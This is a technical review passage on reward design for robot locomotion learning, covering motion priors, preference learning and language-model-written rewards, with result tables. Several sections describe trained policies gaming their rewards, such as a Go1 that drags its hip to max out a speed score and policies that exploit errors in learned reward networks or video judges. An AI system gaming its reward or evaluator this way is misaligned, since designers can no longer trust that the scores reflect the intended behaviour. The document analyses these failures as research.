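Here $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of $\hat A_i$ in the current batch. Multiplying every reward in a group by ten leaves $\hat A$ unchanged, so the designer can balance the groups without worrying about their units, though the weights within each group still matter.

*BeamDojo* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest measurement. It trained the G1 humanoid to cross stepping stones and narrow beams using two critics. One handled the usual locomotion terms, and the other handled a penalty for placing part of a foot off the stone, which applies only when the foot is down. The table gives the success rates in simulation on the hardest terrain, averaged over three training runs.

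| Terrain | Two critics | One critic |
|---|---|---|
| Stepping stones | 91.7% | 55.7% |
| Balancing beams | 94.3% | 70.3% |
| Stepping beams | 97.7% | 94.7% |
| Gaps | 94.3% | 94.3% |

Another table in the paper lists 82.3% for what appears to be the same two-critic policy on hard stepping stones, which is still far above 55.7%. The robot also moved more smoothly with two critics. The hardware trials didn't include the single-critic policy.

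Part of the gain may come from reweighting, because dividing by $\sigma_i$ changes the balance between the groups at every update. A single critic with a heavier foothold penalty might have closed some of the gap. In *Embrace Collisions* (2025), which trains a humanoid to follow motions that bring its whole body into contact with the ground, a single critic eventually performed similarly to several critics but learned much more slowly. In one motion the researchers examined, the single critic also produced a spike in joint acceleration that was absent with several critics.

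A test that differs slightly from training can make the effect of a second critic look larger than it is. In *Critic Architecture Matters*, Yardımcı (2026) compared policies trained with one and two critics on a simulated G1 that walks and reaches for targets. While standing, the two-critic policy reached its targets 3.5 times as fast as the single-critic policy. But the test held the robot's fingers open, and the single-critic policy had learned to move them. When Yardımcı let that policy move the fingers, the ratio fell to 1.3. Each policy came from a single run and the training tasks differed, so the critics may not account for any of the remaining gap.

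### Features that no term or limit mentions

All these methods change how strongly the terms and limits act on the policy, but none adds a feature that the designer left out. For example, a designer might leave out a humanoid's arm motion, but most of these experiments don't test this case. The policies for Atlas, Jeon and colleagues' runner and the G1 on stepping stones control only the legs, so their results can't show whether a robot with free arms would swing them or flail.

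Leg posture can also be missing. Kim and colleagues chose the permitted hip angles for Atlas by hand, using online videos of the robot walking, to stop it from spreading its legs too far apart. Their program could read joint limits from the robot's description file, but those limits presumably allowed the wide stance, because the hips can physically reach it.

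## Copying reference motion and learned style rewards

A recording of a person walking contains the arm swing, the straight knees and the width of the stance. A designer who rewards a robot for moving like the recording doesn't have to think of each feature or write a formula for it. The reward can compare the robot's motion with the recording pose by pose, or it can come from a network trained to distinguish the robot's motion from the recorded motion.

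### Matching a pose at every instant

In motion tracking, the reference supplies a target for every time step, and the reward is a sum of kernels:

$$r_t = \sum_i w_i \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x_{i,t} - x_{i,t}^{\mathrm{ref}}\rVert^2}{\sigma_i^2}\right)$$

Each $x_i$ is a group of measurements, such as the joint angles, the positions of the body parts or the trunk's velocity. Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Whole-Body Humanoid Locomotion via Motion Generation and Motion Tracking*, train a G1 humanoid with six such terms, worth up to 10 per step. The term for its 23 joint angles is

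$$2.5\,\exp\Big(-0.5\sum_{j=1}^{23}(q_j - q_j^{\mathrm{ref}})^2\Big)$$

This term makes the reward depend substantially on posture. If the reference stands with straight legs, the crouch that raised the 35 kg biped's torque penalty by only 0.013 would reduce the term by 2.0. If the reference swings each shoulder by 0.3 rad and the robot keeps its arms still, the term is 0.2 lower at the end of each swing.

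If the reward compares poses only relative to the pelvis, marching in place gets the same reward as walking forward, so Zeng and colleagues compare positions relative to the room instead.

A fixed reference motion is also specific to one terrain. Zhang and colleagues gave their tracker a recorded motion for one obstacle height and then changed the height. For comparison, they used a second network to generate a new reference every half second from the terrain ahead and the goal direction. The table shows success rates for 500 simulated robots per setting.

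| Obstacle | Fixed reference, original height | Fixed reference, new height | Generated reference, new height |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box, 50 → 80 cm | 99.8% | 23.0% | 96.2% |
| Hurdle, 35 → 55 cm | 98.8% | 34.8% | 92.0% |
| Stairs, 20 → 25 cm | 98.0% | 11.4% | 98.6% |

Adding just 5 cm to each stair made the recorded motion nearly useless. The tracker can depart somewhat from its reference because its reward also includes a term for heading towards the goal. When the robot was badly placed to climb a box, it sometimes walked around it instead.

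### Passing as the reference

An adversarial motion prior (AMP) does not prescribe a pose for each moment. A second network, the discriminator $D$, receives two successive states of a body and learns to output 1 if they come from the reference motion and −1 if they come from the robot. Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, train it to minimise

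$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[(D(s,s')-1)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{robot}}\big[(D(s,s')+1)^2\big] + \frac{w_{\mathrm{gp}}}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[\lVert\nabla D(s,s')\rVert^2\big]$$

The last term keeps the output from changing steeply around the reference motion, which makes training more stable. The robot's style reward is

$$r^{\mathrm{style}} = \max\big[0,\; 1 - 0.25\,(D(s,s')-1)^2\big]$$

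and its total reward is $0.35\,r^{\mathrm{task}} + 0.65\,r^{\mathrm{style}}$. The style reward is 1 when the discriminator outputs 1, 0.75 when it outputs 0, and 0 when it outputs −1.

Training repeats four steps:

1. Thousands of simulated robots follow the current policy, and the program records each pair of successive states.
2. The discriminator scores every pair, and the program adds the resulting style reward to the task reward.
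3. PPO adjusts the policy to increase the return.
4. The discriminator trains on new pairs from the robots and the reference, and gets better at separating them.

The reward for a given motion therefore changes during training. This makes the style curve hard to read. With enough training and no gradient penalty, the best discriminator outputs

$$D^* = \frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}} - p_{\mathrm{robot}}}{p_{\mathrm{ref}} + p_{\mathrm{robot}}}$$

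where $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and $p_{\mathrm{robot}}$ are the frequencies of a pair in the two sets of motion. If the robot matches the reference perfectly, $D^*$ is 0 everywhere and the style reward is 0.75. A higher value means that the discriminator has fallen behind, and not that the style is better.

### A German Shepherd in place of thirteen terms

Escontrela and colleagues tested whether a motion prior could replace a long list of style terms. They took 4.5 seconds of motion capture of a German Shepherd pacing, trotting, cantering and turning in place, adapted it to the body of the A1 quadruped, and trained for 16 hours on one graphics card. Apart from the style reward, they rewarded the robot only for tracking linear velocity and yaw rate.

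They compared this policy with one trained on the task reward alone and another trained on Rudin and colleagues' reward, which has thirteen hand-written style terms and mostly the same weights as the Lite3's reward. The table gives results in simulation. Cost of transport counts only positive mechanical work.

| Commanded speed | Speed, motion prior | Speed, thirteen terms | Speed, task only | Cost, motion prior | Cost, thirteen terms | Cost, task only |
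|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m/s | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 1.07 | 1.54 | 14.03 |
| 0.8 m/s | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 1.37 | 8.00 |
| 1.2 m/s | 1.11 | 1.28 | 1.22 | 1.02 | 1.40 | 6.05 |
| 1.6 m/s | 1.52 | 1.67 | 1.61 | 1.12 | 1.41 | 5.18 |

The policy trained only on the task reward tracked speed best, but it did so by vibrating its legs against the ground. The motion prior and the thirteen reward terms both removed the vibration, and they had the same average speed error (0.06 m/s). The policy trained with the motion prior used 21% to 32% less energy than the one trained with the thirteen terms.

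Escontrela and colleagues suggest that the robot inherited economical movement from the dog. That is plausible, but the thirteen-term reward hardly penalises energy, so it is easy to beat on energy use. Fu and colleagues' policies, trained with an explicit energy term on the same type of robot, had costs of transport of 0.26 to 0.77, though the two groups may have counted braking differently. The comparison with the thirteen-term reward shows that a few seconds of data can replace much of the tuning, but not that imitation saves more energy than a well-weighted energy term.

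On the real A1, the policy followed changing speed and turning commands and steered through a course with sharp turns. When the commanded speed rose from 1 to 2 m/s, the robot switched from a pace to a canter, although no reward term specified a gait. Escontrela and colleagues call the canter more efficient at high speed, but they didn't measure a pace at 2 m/s. They never ran the task-only policy on the robot because they considered it too violent. Most of the other hardware evidence is qualitative.

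### Humanoids in 2026

Recent humanoid systems mostly add a motion prior to an ordinary reward rather than replace that reward. Li, Li and colleagues (*TAGA*, 2026) trained a G1 to cross gaps, beams and stepping stones. Their reward combined command tracking, posture and contact terms with an AMP reward based on human recordings. They also trained a policy without the AMP reward and ran 1,000 simulated trials of each policy on six kinds of terrain.

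Without the style reward, the success rate fell by only 0.5 to 3.9 percentage points, which didn't reflect how much the gait worsened. The robot's knees collapsed inwards, its legs stayed bent, and it took short, shuffling steps, especially when turning. Li and colleagues report that this policy was also far less robust on the real robot, but they give no figures.

A single style can be wrong for some terrains. Guo and colleagues address this in T-GMP, which trains the 1.66 m humanoid Kuavo on eight kinds of terrain. They recorded people on each terrain and trained a network to generate suitable motion from a map of the ground ahead. The discriminator also receives the map, so it compares the robot on stairs with motion meant for stairs. The table shows some of their simulation results.

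| | Ordinary reward | Standard AMP | T-GMP | T-GMP, discriminator without map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow beam | 79.7% | 86.7% | 96.9% | 81.4% |
| 30 cm platform | 93.4% | 90.3% | 96.1% | 89.1% |
| Stairs up | 86.3% | 89.1% | 96.5% | 96.1% |
| Stairs down | 85.6% | 82.6% | 93.8% | 82.4% |

Standard AMP did only three points worse than the ordinary reward on the platform and going down stairs. The map's effect on the beam is much larger than these gaps.

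Guo and colleagues also write that the style reward makes the policy "significantly less sensitive to reward weighting", so they could reuse one set of weights with little adjustment. They report this from experience, not from an experiment. A test would vary each weight over a wide range with and without the style reward, as Jeon and colleagues did for potential-based shaping. The claim is plausible for posture terms, which the style reward makes unnecessary. However, the balance between style and task is also a weight, and their table omits it.

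Guo and colleagues could not use the recorded human motion directly, so they trained an expert policy for each terrain and used its recorded motion as the examples. For stairs and beams, they also gave the experts hand-written constraints on the centre of mass and the arms. The way the final robot spreads its arms on a beam therefore comes partly from these constraints and partly from the human data.

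### References from simplified models

A reference motion can also be computed from a model instead of taken from a living body. For Cassie, Green and colleagues used a spring-mass model, which reduces the robot to a 30 kg point on two massless, springy legs. An optimiser found the walking cycle that needed the least effort at each speed from 0 to 2 m/s, in steps of 0.1 m/s. A separate formula gave each swinging foot a smooth path to its next foothold, with 20 cm of clearance.

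The reward gave a weight of 0.3 to matching the model's body velocity, 0.3 to matching its foot positions, and 0.1 to staying on a straight line. The model's point feet have no orientation to copy, so Green and colleagues had to add a term that keeps Cassie's feet level and pointing forwards. A point mass also has no trunk or arms, so on a humanoid such a reference would constrain the upper body no more than a velocity command does.

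The robot can't follow the model exactly either. After training, the policy earned almost 300 of a possible 400 reward per episode. It smoothed out the model's sudden velocity changes at touchdown and placed the feet slightly wider than the model at every speed. Below 1 m/s, the average foot placement error stayed within 10 cm. The real Cassie walked at up to 1.2 m/s with a visibly springy gait.

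The conflict is worse when the reference breaks the laws of physics. Earlier work on Cassie, Green and colleagues note, stretched or compressed a single recorded trajectory to get other speeds, and some of the results were infeasible. A run shows why. If both feet are off the ground for a time $t$, the body must rise by

$$h = \frac{g\,t^2}{8}$$

which is 5 cm for 0.2 s. Played at half speed, the flight lasts 0.4 s and would need a rise of 20 cm, but the reference still shows 5 cm. The robot can match the height or the timing, but not both. More training only finds the compromise that loses the least reward, and that compromise may look like neither the reference nor a good run. Computing a separate motion for each speed avoids most of this.

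A stability function offers another way to use an imperfect reference. Control engineers use such functions, also called Lyapunov functions, to prove that a system returns to its target. In the simplest case, $V = e^2$, where $e$ is the distance from the reference, and the reward penalises the robot whenever

$$\dot V > -\lambda V$$

that is, whenever the error isn't shrinking fast enough. With $\lambda = 2$ per second, a foot 10 cm behind its target avoids the penalty if it catches up at 0.1 m/s or more. An ordinary velocity-matching term would penalise that same catching up, because the foot moves faster than the reference. The stability function makes recovery cheaper, but it can't make an impossible reference possible. If physics prevents the error from shrinking, the penalty remains.

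### A narrow subset of the examples

A discriminator judges individual pairs of states, so a robot might pass by repeating one part of the data and ignoring the rest. In theory this should cost it reward. If the robot uses only half of the reference motion, each of those pairs is twice as common in its own motion as in the data, and with the best discriminator the style reward falls from 0.75 to

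$$1 - \left(\frac{2}{2+1}\right)^2 \approx 0.56$$

If the policy uses only a tenth of the recorded motion, the style reward falls to 0.17. A real discriminator learns more slowly than this calculation assumes, and the gradient penalty makes it less sensitive. With Escontrela and colleagues' weights, the drop to 0.56 lowers the total reward by 0.13 per step, which the robot could recover if the narrower repertoire raised its task reward by 0.36. The team also starts each training episode from a random moment in the recordings, which gives the policy practice with every gait in them.

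Guo and colleagues report that standard AMP can merge distinct styles into one. They scored how clearly each policy's motions on different terrains fall into separate groups, with higher scores being better. T-GMP scored 0.127 and standard AMP 0.095. But a version of T-GMP without the motion generator scored 0.168, even though the paper describes its motions as disordered, so the score can't establish that AMP's styles had merged.

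### Style against the command

The discriminator used by Escontrela and colleagues receives the trunk's velocity as one of its inputs. It can therefore distinguish the robot from the dog when the robot moves at a speed the dog never used, even if its legs move like a dog's. If the robot moves 0.1 m/s too slowly and the linear-velocity term has a weight of 1 within the task reward, the robot loses 0.033 in reward per step. An increase of 0.05 in the style reward would offset that loss.

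Their policy was too slow at all four speeds, by 0.03 to 0.09 m/s. This is consistent with a pull towards the recorded motion, but the policy with thirteen terms was too fast by similar amounts, so a bias this small need not come from imitation. Style also competes with balance. In Chaikovskaya and colleagues' comparison, the policy with the most natural-looking gait recovered from the fewest pushes.

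### Borrowed bodies and sliding feet

Retargeting, which converts human motion to a robot's proportions, can produce motion that the robot can't perform. Guo and colleagues found floating feet and excessive body tilt in their retargeted motion. Sliding feet are another common artefact, and a difference in leg length can cause them. Suppose a person with 0.9 m legs walks at 1.2 m/s, and a robot with 0.6 m legs copies the joint angles at the same pace. The robot's planted foot moves backwards relative to its trunk at 0.8 m/s. If the reference still moves the trunk forwards at 1.2 m/s, the foot has to slide forwards at 0.4 m/s, and a robot rewarded for matching the reference is rewarded for sliding its foot.

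Slowing the reference trunk to 0.8 m/s fixes this example, but turning, uneven ground and different foot shapes need more than rescaling. Guo et al. and Zhang et al. therefore train a policy to follow the retargeted motion in a physics simulator, then use that policy's motion as the reference. This removes physically impossible movements, since the simulator can't produce them. It may leave some sliding, which is physically possible, and neither paper measures how much remains.

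A motion prior can fail to penalize foot sliding even when the reference motion has none. T-GMP's reference states contain joint angles, joint speeds and the positions of the hands and feet relative to the trunk, but not the trunk's velocity. If the legs move correctly for 0.8 m/s, its discriminator gives the same score whether the trunk travels at 0.8 or 1.2 m/s. Only a separate penalty on foot slip distinguishes the two cases.

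### Errors that an average hides

Tracking scores average over body parts and over time, and they can miss a robot's drift. Zeng and colleagues tested a G1 policy on recordings it had not trained on. The robot's average position error relative to its own pelvis was 3.9 cm when the targets moved along with it and 4.0 cm when they stayed fixed in the room. But with the moving targets nothing corrected the robot's drift, and it completed only 26% of the motions without straying too far, compared with 98% for the fixed targets.

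Brief errors are even easier to miss. Suppose a foot comes down 1 m/s too fast for a single control step. If Zeng and colleagues' velocity term averages over 14 body parts, the reward falls by 0.07 for that step. In a ten-second motion at 50 Hz, that is about 1/40,000 of the available reward, yet the impact could damage a gearbox. They also count a motion as failed if any tracked part strays too far from the reference at any moment, which detects a stumble but not a hard landing.

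The closest measured case is Müller and colleagues' walking snowman. Its reward already favoured copying the animation, but it still needed a separate penalty to make its footsteps quieter.

### The penalties that remain

Tracking and style rewards have replaced many posture terms. None of the three rewards below includes a penalty for departing from a default pose or a bonus for time in the air, but most of the effort penalties remain.

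| Penalty | Guo and colleagues (motion prior) | Zhang and colleagues (tracking) | Zeng and colleagues (tracking) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of action | yes, two terms | yes, two terms | yes |
| Joint limits | position | position and speed | position |
| Torque or power | both | torque, and torque above the limit | none |
| Acceleration | joints | body parts | none |
| Foot slip and contact force | both | none | none |
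| Falling | fall penalty | none | survival bonus |

Recorded motion shows where a body went but not which motor commands would take a robot there. A reward that compares poses therefore barely distinguishes smooth commands from rapidly switching ones, so Green and colleagues still needed their smoothness term even though most of the reward was tied to the reference. Motion capture also doesn't record torque, motor heat or contact force. A robot's joint limits differ from a person's, so they have to come from the robot's specifications.

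It is less clear how much each penalty still contributes. Escontrela and colleagues' A1 walked on hardware without any of these penalties, so a motion prior can be enough for a small quadruped. The main experiments on the three humanoid systems don't vary the effort penalties. Guo and colleagues did test one hand-written contact term, which penalises toes close to a stair edge and soles that overhang it. Without it, success going down stairs fell from 93.8% to 85.9%, even though the discriminator had examples of stair descent for comparison.

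## Rewards learned from preferences or written by language models

Copying a motion requires an example of it, but a person without a recording can often say which of two gaits looks more like a canter, and can describe the difference in words. Preference learning fits a reward network to such comparisons. Other methods have a language model write the reward as program code.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

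Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained the simulated one-legged Hopper to do a backflip. A backflip is easy to recognise but awkward to write as a formula. The method has four steps:

1. The robot follows its current policy, and the program cuts its motion into short clips.
2. A person watches two clips and picks the better one.
3. A reward network $\hat r$ learns to give the preferred clip a higher total.
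4. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on $\hat r$, and the new policy supplies new clips.

The Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, connects the totals to the choices. The probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\exp\sum_t \hat r(s_t^A, a_t^A)}{\exp\sum_t \hat r(s_t^A, a_t^A) + \exp\sum_t \hat r(s_t^B, a_t^B)}$$

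where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$. If A's total is higher by 1, the predicted probability is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

A comparison between two clips depends only on the difference between their total rewards. If the clips have the same length, adding a constant to every step's reward changes both totals equally, so the comparisons can't determine that constant. The constant matters for a walking robot when a fall ends the episode, because it then acts as a bonus or penalty for survival.

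An adversarial motion prior also trains a network to score motion, but it needs recordings of the desired style. Preference learning doesn't, so a rater can ask for a motion that nobody has recorded.

### A language model as the rater

People may have to judge thousands of pairs of clips. Jian, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *LAPP*, gave this job to a language model, GPT-4o mini, while training a Go2 quadruped in simulation. The model reads each clip as a list of numbers rather than watching video. On flat ground, the list contains the velocity command, the trunk's velocity, height and orientation, and which feet are touching the ground. In the prompt, the researchers describe the desired behaviour, such as a bounding gait, and tell the model to adapt its criteria as training advances, so that standing up matters most at first and gait matters more later. The queries for one training run cost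 about $3.

Because the model makes mistakes, Jian and colleagues assume that 15% of its labels are random. If the reward network predicts a probability $P$ for a choice, training uses $0.85P + 0.075$ instead. This limits the effect of a few wrong labels, since each adds at most $-\ln 0.075 \approx 2.6$ to the training loss, even if the network gave that choice a probability near zero. *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) swaps the order of the two clips, queries the model again, and discards the pair if the answers disagree. Both precautions work against random errors, but neither helps if the model consistently labels the wrong gait as better.

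LAPP doesn't replace the hand-written reward $r_E$. It adds the learned one to it:

$$r = r_E + \beta\,\hat r$$

with $\beta = 1$ for walking. The clearest results concern step frequency at a commanded 1.5 m/s. The table compares LAPP with the hand-written reward alone and with Eureka, a program in which a language model writes the reward.

| Instruction | LAPP | Eureka | Hand-written reward alone |
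|---|---|---|---|
| Step faster | 4.54 steps/s | 3.06 steps/s | 2.78 steps/s |
| Step slower | 1.67 steps/s | 2.38 steps/s | 2.78 steps/s |

For this task, the reward network receives the last eight time steps. If the policy runs at the usual 50 Hz, these steps cover 0.16 s, about a quarter of a slow stride step. The network therefore can't measure step frequency directly and probably rewards something correlated with it, such as how far the legs lift. This fits the robots' motion, since those that stepped quickly barely raised their feet, while those that stepped slowly took high, long strides.

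For the bounding gait, Jian and colleagues measured error by counting how often one front foot touched the ground without the other, and did the same for the hind feet. LAPP had the lowest error. A robot that stood still or dragged both hind feet would have no error on this measure, but the footfall plots show that LAPP's front feet landed together, followed by its hind feet together. Eureka synchronised only the hind feet.

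LAPP also produced a full backflip on a simulated Go2, while the hand-written reward and Eureka reached average maximum rotations of 49 and 53 degrees. To make the task easier, the robot in all three cases first learned to jump, started some episodes in mid-air and trained at a reduced weight. LAPP also kept a hand-written backflip reward and used $\beta = 50$. Jian and colleagues describe the task as beyond the reach of hand-designed rewards, but they cite earlier work that solved it with a separate hand-written reward for each of five stages, which takes more manual reward design than LAPP.

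On the real Go2, policies trained with LAPP trotted, bounded, and climbed up and down stairs with 17 cm steps. Policies trained with the other two methods often stumbled and fell on the stairs. Training stopped at the same point for all three methods, so the comparison measures how fast they learn.

### Exploiting errors in the learned reward

A reward network is accurate only for motions similar to the clips it learned from, and training moves the policy towards whatever the network scores highly. Suppose 100 gaits are equally good, and the network's score for each has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring gait will then appear about 2.5 points better than average. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the network would predict that people prefer it to an average gait 92% of the time, although they would be indifferent. A policy search effectively compares far more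 than 100 gaits, and it can reach motions unlike any in the training clips, for which the errors may be larger.

If the policy finds a motion that the reward network overrates, the usual remedy is to collect new clips from the current policy, label them and refit the network. The new clips include the motion, so the rater can mark it down. Jian and colleagues retrain on recent clips only. They also train nine networks and average the three that best predict held-out labels. Averaging reduces the networks' independent errors, but not the errors they share because they learn from the same rater.

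Jian and colleagues tested how older data affects training on a task in which two robot hands pick up a kettle and a cup and pour. When the network trained on clips from the whole run, success rose and then fell to 20%. The same happened with a simpler network that ignored past states, whereas the full method reached 99%. They suspect that misleading learned rewards destabilised the policy. A plot of the learned reward over the same period would help show whether this was reward hacking.

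Refitting can't correct an error that the rater makes every time. In the flat-ground experiments, the language model receives no torques, contact forces or joint angles, so it can't distinguish a soft footfall from a stomp if the trunk moves the same way. New clips don't help because they leave out the same data. The hand-written reward has to cover these features. Jian and colleagues chose the variables by hand, which they name as a limitation.

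Another way to limit exploitation is to use learned preferences only to choose gait parameters. *Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning*, a 2025 paper, uses a language model to turn an instruction into several candidate sets of these parameters. A user ranks the candidates, and preference learning uses the rankings to search for the best set. An error in the learned preference can then lead only to another gait that the parameters allow, but the user can't get a style that the parameters don't cover.

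### Eureka's loop

Eureka (2023) keeps the reward as readable code. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *DrEureka*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, describe how it works:

1. A language model receives a description of the task and the simulator's code, and writes several reward functions.
2. The program trains a policy on each.
3. It scores every policy with a separate task score $F$.
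4. It sends the model the best reward so far, the policy's score and the values of each reward term during training. The model then writes improved rewards, and the loop repeats.

When Jian and colleagues ran Eureka for comparison, they used five rounds of 16 rewards, or 80 training runs.

The prompt advises the language model to rescale, rewrite or drop any reward term whose value hardly changes, on the grounds that training evidently can't improve it. But if the robot already satisfies the term, dropping the term could allow the fault it prevents.

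Ma and colleagues show one round of this exchange for a task in which a simulated Go1 quadruped balances on a ball. The initial reward gave 1 point per step for keeping the trunk high enough and included a smoothness penalty with a weight of 0.1. The language model raised the penalty's weight to 0.5. It also doubled the height term and put it inside an exponential, writing that this would give training a smoother slope to follow. The average score during training rose from 116 to 408.

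The exponential term divides the height by 10, so lifting the trunk by 10 cm changes the term by only 1%. In effect, the language model's revision doubled a survival bonus and made a penalty five times as large. A revision can therefore work for reasons other than those in the model's explanation, and with one training run per reward, chance may also have contributed.

Reward code written by a language model can also fail to run. Zhu and colleagues, who built AURA, found that only 8% of the reward functions that Eureka generated for ANYmal ran successfully. AURA has its language models fill in structured files and checks them before training, and 99% of its attempts ran. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the robots differed and AURA's figure covers whole training plans. Code that runs can still produce a poor gait.

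Human feedback can also replace the task score. In *ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2026), people give feedback on videos of the trained policies, and a language model uses it to rewrite the reward functions. This removes the need for a formula for $F$, but someone has to watch the videos in every round.

### Why selection can remove safety terms

Eureka keeps the rewards whose policies score highest in simulation. Ma and colleagues argue that this favours rewards without safety terms, because a robot can often raise its simulated score by overloading its motors or moving unnaturally. A reward with a torque penalty produces a slower policy with a lower score, so the search discards that reward, even if the language model proposes such penalties in every round.

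The score they used for running shows how this happens. The Go1 had to run at 2 m/s, and its score at each step was

$$F = \exp\left(-\frac{(v_x - 2)^2}{0.25}\right)$$

This is the ordinary tracking kernel, so a robot that drags itself along at 2 m/s gets full marks.

DrEureka adds a safety instruction to the task description. The instruction specifies steady motion with minimal changes in action, a level torso about 0.34 m high, and legs that move smoothly and stay within their joint limits. The resulting reward is the product of five factors, one each for speed, height, orientation, joint limits and smoothness. A torso 10 cm too low reduces the total by 39%. Without the instruction, the final reward has only a speed term and penalties on changes in action and on the torso's rotation.

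| | Speed in simulation | Speed on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| With safety instruction | 1.70 m/s | 1.21 m/s |
| Without | 1.83 m/s | 0 m/s |

The policy trained without the instruction dragged three of its feet and its hip along the ground, and the real robot fell on its face at the starting line. The search would still have chosen this policy over the safer one, because it earned 0.89 per step on the selection score, compared with 0.70, assuming both robots ran at a steady speed.

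This is good evidence for the argument, though it compares only one final reward from each version. Neither policy was trained with domain randomisation (varying friction, mass and other physical properties in simulation), so randomisation can't explain the difference between them.

Across several real surfaces, DrEureka's policies ran 34% faster than policies trained with a human-designed reward and randomisation. This result depends on the randomisation as well as the reward, since the language model also chooses which properties to vary and how much. Tests on a 5 m indoor track separate the two contributions.

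| Reward | Domain randomisation | Real speed |
|---|---|---|
| Human-designed | Human-designed | 1.32 ± 0.44 m/s |
| DrEureka | Human-designed | 1.35 ± 0.16 m/s |
| DrEureka | DrEureka, average of 16 versions | 1.66 ± 0.25 m/s |
| DrEureka | DrEureka, best of 16 versions | 1.83 ± 0.07 m/s |

With the same randomisation, the two rewards gave almost the same speed, so most of the gain came from the randomisation. The human-designed policy also learned to follow a range of speeds, while DrEureka's trained only for 2 m/s. On this evidence, a language model can match a hand-written running reward when the prompt specifies the right posture.

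### ROOT: video critique and a record of past attempts

A task score doesn't reflect a dragging hip unless someone measures it. Sadikoglu and colleagues therefore give Gemini 3.1 Pro video of each trained policy from several angles, and the model describes how the behavior departs from the request. Their program, ROOT, stores each attempt as a node in a tree, linked to the earlier reward that it modified. Each node contains the critique, the reward code, the policy and the measurements from training.

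Language models in three roles plan the next attempt. The first proposes a change after comparing earlier results, the second looks for flaws in the proposal and for earlier attempts it overlooked, and the third chooses which reward to modify and how. If several changes to one reward have failed, the search can return to an older, partly successful version. The proposer is instructed to trust the measurements over the video description when they disagree, for example on whether the robot moved at all.

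Sadikoglu and colleagues compared ROOT with five other methods on simulated robots. The table shows results for four of the methods on five tasks. Text2Reward also has a language model write reward code. The LAPP version used here drops the hand-written reward and relies on preferences alone. The Ant is a simple simulated four-legged body. Each cell gives the video judges' alignment score, out of 5, followed by an accuracy computed from the simulator.

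| Task | Eureka | Text2Reward | LAPP, preferences only | ROOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go2 trot | 4.67, 79.6% | 4.50, 78.1% | 3.94, 0.0% | 4.67, 86.8% |
| Go2 pace | 4.56, 74.9% | 4.39, 77.5% | 4.17, 7.5% | 4.50, 78.4% |
| Go2 canter | 2.78, 0.8% | 2.72, 67.8% | 3.22, 70.8% | 3.61, 70.5% |
| Ant crab-crawl | 2.56, 1.8% | 2.72, 65.2% | 3.39, 31.2% | 4.44, 47.7% |
| Ant spider-creep | 2.06, 1.0% | 3.56, 15.9% | 3.89, 54.4% | 3.89, 35.5% |

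ROOT's advantage is largest on the unusual gaits. On the canter, a three-beat gait, it beat Eureka by a wide margin on both measures, but its accuracy was no better than LAPP's and only slightly better than Text2Reward's. On the crab-crawl, the judges clearly preferred ROOT, although Text2Reward's foot contacts were more accurate. The two measures cover different parts of the request, which asked for a low, stable body as well as coordinated legs.

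People also compared videos from ROOT with videos from the other methods on the canter and the two Ant tasks. Excluding ties, they preferred ROOT in 51% to 63% of comparisons, depending on the task. This preference is modest, given that some of the other methods' policies had almost no gait accuracy.

When Sadikoglu and colleagues removed the program's access to past attempts, average accuracy on those three tasks fell from 51% to 11%, and removing the video critique as well lowered it to 2%. They didn't test a version that kept past attempts but had no video. The reported uncertainties cover repeated tests of one selected policy, so they don't show how much the results would vary if the search were repeated.

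ROOT's trot was also tested on a real Go2, with seven or eight trials per controller. It had a more regular rhythm than the manufacturer's predictive controller or a policy trained on a hand-written reward, though the predictive controller synchronised the diagonal legs more closely on average. For trotting and pacing, ROOT's prompt requires terms for orientation, trunk height, air time, contact timing and the sideways spacing of the feet. The regular trot therefore partly reflects terms the designers chose in advance.

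### The judge and the selection score

Using the same model to guide a search and grade its result would reward policies that exploit that model's mistakes. ROOT avoids this by using Gemini 3.1 Pro to guide the search and three other models (Seed 2.1 Turbo, Gemma 4 31B and GLM-4.6V) to give the final scores, without telling them which method produced a video. The separation isn't complete, because different models can miss the same faults. ROOT also picks its final policy by comparing the descriptions recorded during the search, so a fault that Gemini missed can remain in the final policy.

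The final judges did tend to overlook footfall errors. They rated Eureka's canter slightly above Text2Reward's (2.78 against 2.72), although Eureka's accuracy, which counts correct three-beat cycles and survival, was 0.8% and Text2Reward's was 67.8%. They also gave LAPP's trot 3.94 despite an accuracy of zero. That case is less clear, because the trot's accuracy multiplies survival, speed, coordination and smoothness, so a zero in any one of them makes the whole score zero. Sadikoglu and colleagues themselves conclude that video ratings can't establish correct coordination. In BIRD's tests, too, a video judge was least reliable on the policies with the highest benchmark scores.

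These methods are attractive mainly because a designer can ask for posture in words. "Keep the body low" takes less effort than a height term with a suitable target and weight, and DrEureka's short safety instruction was enough to replace a dragging gait with one that ran on hardware. But someone still has to think of the feature. DrEureka's instruction states the torso height in metres, and its prompt for the ball task even suggests a torque weight of about 0.00001, the same as in the Lite3's reward. The evidence on style comes mostly from four-legged robots. Zhu and colleagues trained a humanoid but scored it on survival, speed tracking and foot air time, so the results don't show whether written instructions can produce a natural arm swing or straight knees.

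Choosing the highest-rated of many candidates favors policies that the judge overrates, just as policy training favors behavior that a reward network overrates. If 80 policies are equally good and the judge's ratings have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the winner's rating will be about 1.2 points too high on average. Rating the winner again with a second judge removes the inflation caused by independent errors, but not the inflation caused by errors that both judges share.

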